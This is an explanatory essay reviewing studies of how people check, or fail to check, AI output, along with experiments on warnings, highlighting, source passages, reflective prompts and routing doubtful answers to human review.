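Chat records suggest that people question AI less when it produces something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026 and used another Claude model to classify what users did. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

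In those conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

Polished work may discourage questions, but Anthropic offers other explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less when designing an app than in a legal analysis, and users may check the work outside the chat by testing the app or showing a document to a colleague. Running the code, the scientific programmers' most common check, would often not appear in a conversation.

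### Mistakes that became public

In 2023, *Forbes* reported that a lawyer had used ChatGPT in a court case and cited cases that did not exist, and that a judge was considering sanctions. Like the invented football match and the references in *PNAS* that could not be found, the mistake reached people who were entitled to assume that someone had checked it.

Such cases show that unchecked output can do harm in serious work, but not how often it does, because nobody counts the court filings in which a lawyer used AI without trouble.

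Public cases are also likely to overrepresent invented references. An opponent can prove that a cited court case doesn't exist, but a misleading summary of a real one may pass as a difference of opinion.

### Why reported and observed checking differ

Three-quarters of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they check AI output at least some of the time. In experiments, people appear far less careful. People solving puzzles followed about four in five of the wrong AI answers they consulted. People with a video assistant both asked it and then watched the relevant part of the video for only 8% to 16% of questions.

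The results differ partly because the survey measures the share of people who check, while the experiments measure the share of answers checked. Suppose the 13% who said "always" check every answer, the 62% who check only some of the time do so for one answer in ten, and everyone else checks none. If all of them use AI equally often, they check about 19% of answers, so the survey and the video experiment could both be right.

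The word "check" also covers very different kinds of effort. Someone who rereads a summary only for tone has checked it in the ordinary sense, but would still accept a planted false claim. Even a serious check can miss an error, so a high rate of following AI output does not prove that people did not check it.

People may check less in experiments than in ordinary use, because participants usually have little at stake and many experiments prevent them from looking things up. One of the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues, a pharmacist, double-checked documents for her professional record because a mistake might lead to suspension. She might be much less careful with an experimental puzzle worth 20 cents. But ordinary users often face deadlines, and months of good experience with a chatbot may make them less suspicious than a participant using one for the first time.

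People may also exaggerate their diligence, particularly when a researcher asks about it directly. Exaggeration is unlikely to explain everything, since many of the same respondents admitted to unflattering habits. Nearly a quarter of those who answered Kelley and colleagues said they rarely or never check, and half of the developers admitted approving code they didn't fully understand. If people do exaggerate, the true figures are higher. To measure the exaggeration, researchers would need to ask people how often they check and then record what the same people do with their own work.

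## Tests of ways to make users check

Some researchers prompt a randomly chosen group of people to check an AI's output. If that group does better than others using the same AI, the others were losing part of the benefit of assistance by checking too little. Shaw and Nave used pay and feedback for a similar purpose, but these also improved people's work without AI. Most other tests change what appears on the screen.

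More checking doesn't always produce a better result, though. Users know where to look when a warning is about a particular number, but not when it is a general reminder to be careful. A prompt to check can also make people reject correct output or spend more time checking than the errors justify, so a fall in overreliance doesn't by itself show that users are better off.

### Marking doubtful content

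In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured what people lose when they don't check. They asked 90 online participants to choose one car from each pair for a delivery business, where the better car had more cargo space for its length. Some people had an ordinary search engine, and others had a tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered questions directly. GPT-3.5 tended to get the cargo space of one car in the last pair wrong, because it gave the figure for when the rear seats are up.

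| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choice, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Rating of the experience, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The three-point difference on the first four pairs could be due to chance, so the language model's clear benefits were speed and a more pleasant experience. Over all five pairs, its users were right about 86% of the time, compared with 92% for people using the search engine.

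Of the 51 people with the language model, 27 received a wrong answer about the last pair, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them asked again about a particular car or measurement. The other 24 chose correctly, but not necessarily because they were suspicious. Some had put the question in their own words and happened to get a correct answer. Most of those who were wrong after a single search had pasted in the question as it stood. People rated the two tools as about equally reliable.

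The second experiment tested warnings. Language models choose each piece of text according to probabilities, and Spatharioti and colleagues used these as a measure of the model's confidence. They gave 120 people a tool that ran on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw those numbers in red and the rest in green.

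On the pair that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red markings and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easier pairs was about the same in every group, so the markings did not noticeably lead people to reject correct answers. People with markings took somewhat longer, because more of them searched again. They also rated the tool slightly lower, but the difference was not significant.

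These warnings were better than most real ones would be. The researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the last pair, so errors and red markings tended to appear together, and a second search would usually correct the mistake. Even so, of the 31 people shown markings who began the last pair by asking for a full comparison, only 15 made a useful follow-up search. On the previous pair, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 did.

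A field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture tested markings on longer documents. It involved 140 research professionals, according to Fortune (2024). Participants had 70 hours to submit two summaries of company profiles, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. They received text from ChatGPT and could consult any other source. One group saw plain text. Another saw likely errors marked in orange and a list of missing information below the text. A third group also saw purple markings on passages that matched the prompt or other sources. The marking tool did not exist yet, so the researchers made the markings partly by hand.

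| | Plain text | Errors and omissions marked | Correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People with plain text also missed 31% more errors than people with markings in the first summary and 10% more in the second. People with markings still overlooked about half of the omissions, even though the missing information was printed on the page.

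Marking correct text seems to have added reading time and little else, so marking only errors and omissions looks like the better design. But each group had only about 47 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in time.

The article gives no figure for correct statements that people removed, so the errors they caught can't be weighed against the good text they lost. It also gives no separate result for the errors that the researchers left unmarked. That result would be useful because people may assume unmarked text is correct.

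The markings had no significant effect on people's trust in AI or their willingness to use it. People who saw them were no more likely to say they knew what kinds of errors to look for. They caught more errors when the errors were marked, but may have learned little about finding errors themselves.

### The trade-off between overreliance and underreliance

Marking the advice was less effective in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the contents of jars before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw ordinary advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with words the model had given a low probability highlighted in red. The fourth group received an implicit answer, which gave GPT-4o's reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion.

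The table covers logic questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The last two columns combine both kinds of mistake, and their values depend on how often the AI is right in such disagreements.

| | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Mistakes if AI is right in 50% | Mistakes if AI is right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
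| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 36.5% | 30.5% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 39.5% | 41.5% |

Highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced overreliance, but people who saw them also rejected more of the correct advice. Those increases in underreliance were not statistically significant, but if they are real, they cancel much of the gain even when the AI is right only half the time. No group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the group given ordinary advice.

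A simple rule shows when such a trade is worthwhile. Suppose a prompt makes people accept *x* percentage points less of the wrong advice and *y* points less of the right advice, and the AI is right in a share *q* of disagreements. The prompt reduces mistakes only if

(1 − *q*)*x* > *qy*, or *q* < *x*/(*x* + *y*).

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, so it would help only if the AI were right in fewer than 56% of disagreements. For implicit answers, the limit is about 70%. A prompt that makes people more sceptical of all advice therefore helps when the AI is unreliable, but does more harm as the AI improves.

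The rule treats accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally serious, but often they aren't. A lawyer who cites an invented case may lose far more than one who leaves out a real one. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, highlighting would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting right advice. This calculation assumes that people would respond to a more accurate AI in the same way.

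The disclaimer was the only prompt that improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and it took people little extra time. However, the result was only narrowly significant, was one of many comparisons, and did not recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes, much as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times.

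In the jar task, implicit answers made people rely less on both helpful and harmful advice. The share of advice that changed people's estimates at all fell from 91% to 67% for helpful advice and from 85% to 57% for harmful advice. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate. They found the advice less helpful with any of the three prompts, and those who saw highlighting also rated it as less accurate.

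Highlighting may have worked better for cars because a number with a low probability is quite likely to be wrong, whereas an improbable word in a long argument may only be an unusual phrasing. People comparing cars could also search again. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so the highlighting gave them a reason to doubt the advice but no good way to check it.

### Source passages and AI explanations

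Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of evidence that people could use to settle doubts about an AI's answers. Their 162 participants judged details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, while others had the three passages that best matched the answer or an explanation written by a language model.

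The first two rows of the table are reported results. The last two are approximate because they are calculated from the overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted.

| | Full article | Source passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
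| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made very different mistakes. People with AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers and nearly all of the right ones. People with source passages caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with passages may have rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it.

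People found both short forms of evidence easier to use than the full article, and reported less effort. Those with AI explanations also placed more trust in the AI that produced the answers. Confidence averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group, including one that missed about 60% of the errors.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were not independent checks. It did sometimes explain why a wrong answer was wrong. An explanation that gave the evidence for and against an answer might mislead people less.

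When the answer was a single fact, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence. When the answer combined information from several parts of an article, people with the full article did significantly better than people with AI explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, but that difference was not significant.

The analysis excluded articles for which participants had opened little or none of the evidence. The results are therefore a good guide to how well people check with each kind of evidence, but not to how many would check at all.

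### Questions and feedback

Another approach is to make people answer a question before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people and five writing tasks. For each task, an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers recorded whether each person identified the planted error or correctly reported that there was none.

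Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. In the direct comparison, however, it significantly outperformed only the what-if question, not the button.

A statistical model that adjusts for the task and for participants' attitudes gives the opposite result. It estimates accuracy at 33% with the question about assumptions, 52% with the button and 58% with the what-if question. The model also reverses the results for the tasks, with people more accurate when a plan contained an error, whereas in the direct comparison they were less accurate. Both reversals would occur if one of the analyses had counted right judgements as wrong. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is not good evidence that either question helps people catch errors.

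The questions had no clear effect on how often people rejected good drafts or on the overall mental effort they reported. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not clearly improve their judgements. A designer who chose prompts by asking users which they liked could easily choose one that does nothing. Ghosh and colleagues also cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which the most effective prompts were often the ones people found frustrating.

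Prompts can also address lost practice, which is a problem even when the AI makes no mistakes. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes an experiment with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. After each exercise, some people saw a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer they had worked out themselves, but only 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Some had both. Everyone then took a test without AI.

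| | Exercises with a request for the complete answer | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Notes | 13% | 67% |
| Points | 15% | 58% |
| Notes and points | 10% | 64% |

Across the four groups with AI, the notes reduced requests for complete answers by about 5 percentage points and raised test scores by about 5.5 points. The points treatment had no significant effect on either measure, but it made people less likely to use the assistant at all. The notes mainly made people less likely to ask for one complete answer after another.

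The evidence for the notes is modest. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, both effects would narrowly miss statistical significance. The final test also came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the gain lasted.

Because the assistant's answers were meant to be correct, the experiment did not measure whether people catch errors.

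The notes did not make people significantly better at predicting their test scores. Like the markings at Accenture, they seem to have changed what people did without improving how well they judged their own ability. Designers may therefore be able to improve how people use AI without first correcting users' overconfidence.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

All of these prompts leave people to judge every answer. An alternative is to accept the AI's output automatically when it is likely to be right and send people only the doubtful cases. Agarwal and colleagues' results favour this approach, since people who overruled a fairly confident AI tended to make its judgements worse.

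Suppose an AI extracts 1,000 details from a set of articles and gets 50 wrong. It marks 200 as doubtful, including 40 of the errors. Suppose also that people who check an answer against the full article do as well as those in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, who caught 74% of wrong answers and rejected 9% of right ones.

| | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
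| Accept everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | None |
| Check everything | 13 | 86 | 99 | 12.7 hours |
| Check only the 200 doubtful answers | 20 | 14 | 34 | 2.5 hours |

Checking everything produces the most mistakes, because even a small rate of false alarms adds up over 950 right answers. Checking only the doubtful answers produces the fewest mistakes and takes a fifth of the time. Checking everything would still be better if a missed error did at least about ten times as much harm as a rejected right answer. It would also compare better if people checked answers a second time before rejecting them.

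People might check the doubtful pile differently from the full set. In the experiment, 30% of the answers were wrong, which is fairly close to the 20% in the doubtful pile but well above the 5% in the full set. Someone who worked through 1,000 answers and rarely found a mistake would probably become less suspicious, and so miss more errors but reject fewer right answers.

The method depends on how reliably the AI marks the answers it gets wrong. If it marked 200 answers at random, they would include only about 10 of the 50 errors. People would make about 60 mistakes, more than the 50 they would make by accepting everything. Spatharioti and colleagues caution that a model's probabilities don't necessarily match its accuracy, and that training a model on human preferences can make the match worse. An invented football match would not be marked if the model had given it a high probability.

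Nobody looks at the automated answers, so an organisation would need to check a random sample of them to estimate how many are wrong. In the example, 10 of the 800 automated answers are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain none of them about a quarter of the time, so one clean sample would be weak evidence that the answers are safe.

Reliable cases are also easier to separate from doubtful ones in some kinds of work than in others. Users can accept or check each database entry on its own, but a report is harder to divide because its sentences depend on one another and an important omission has no sentence that can be marked as doubtful. The staff at Accenture caught many more omissions when they had a list of what was missing, but people had helped to prepare that list.
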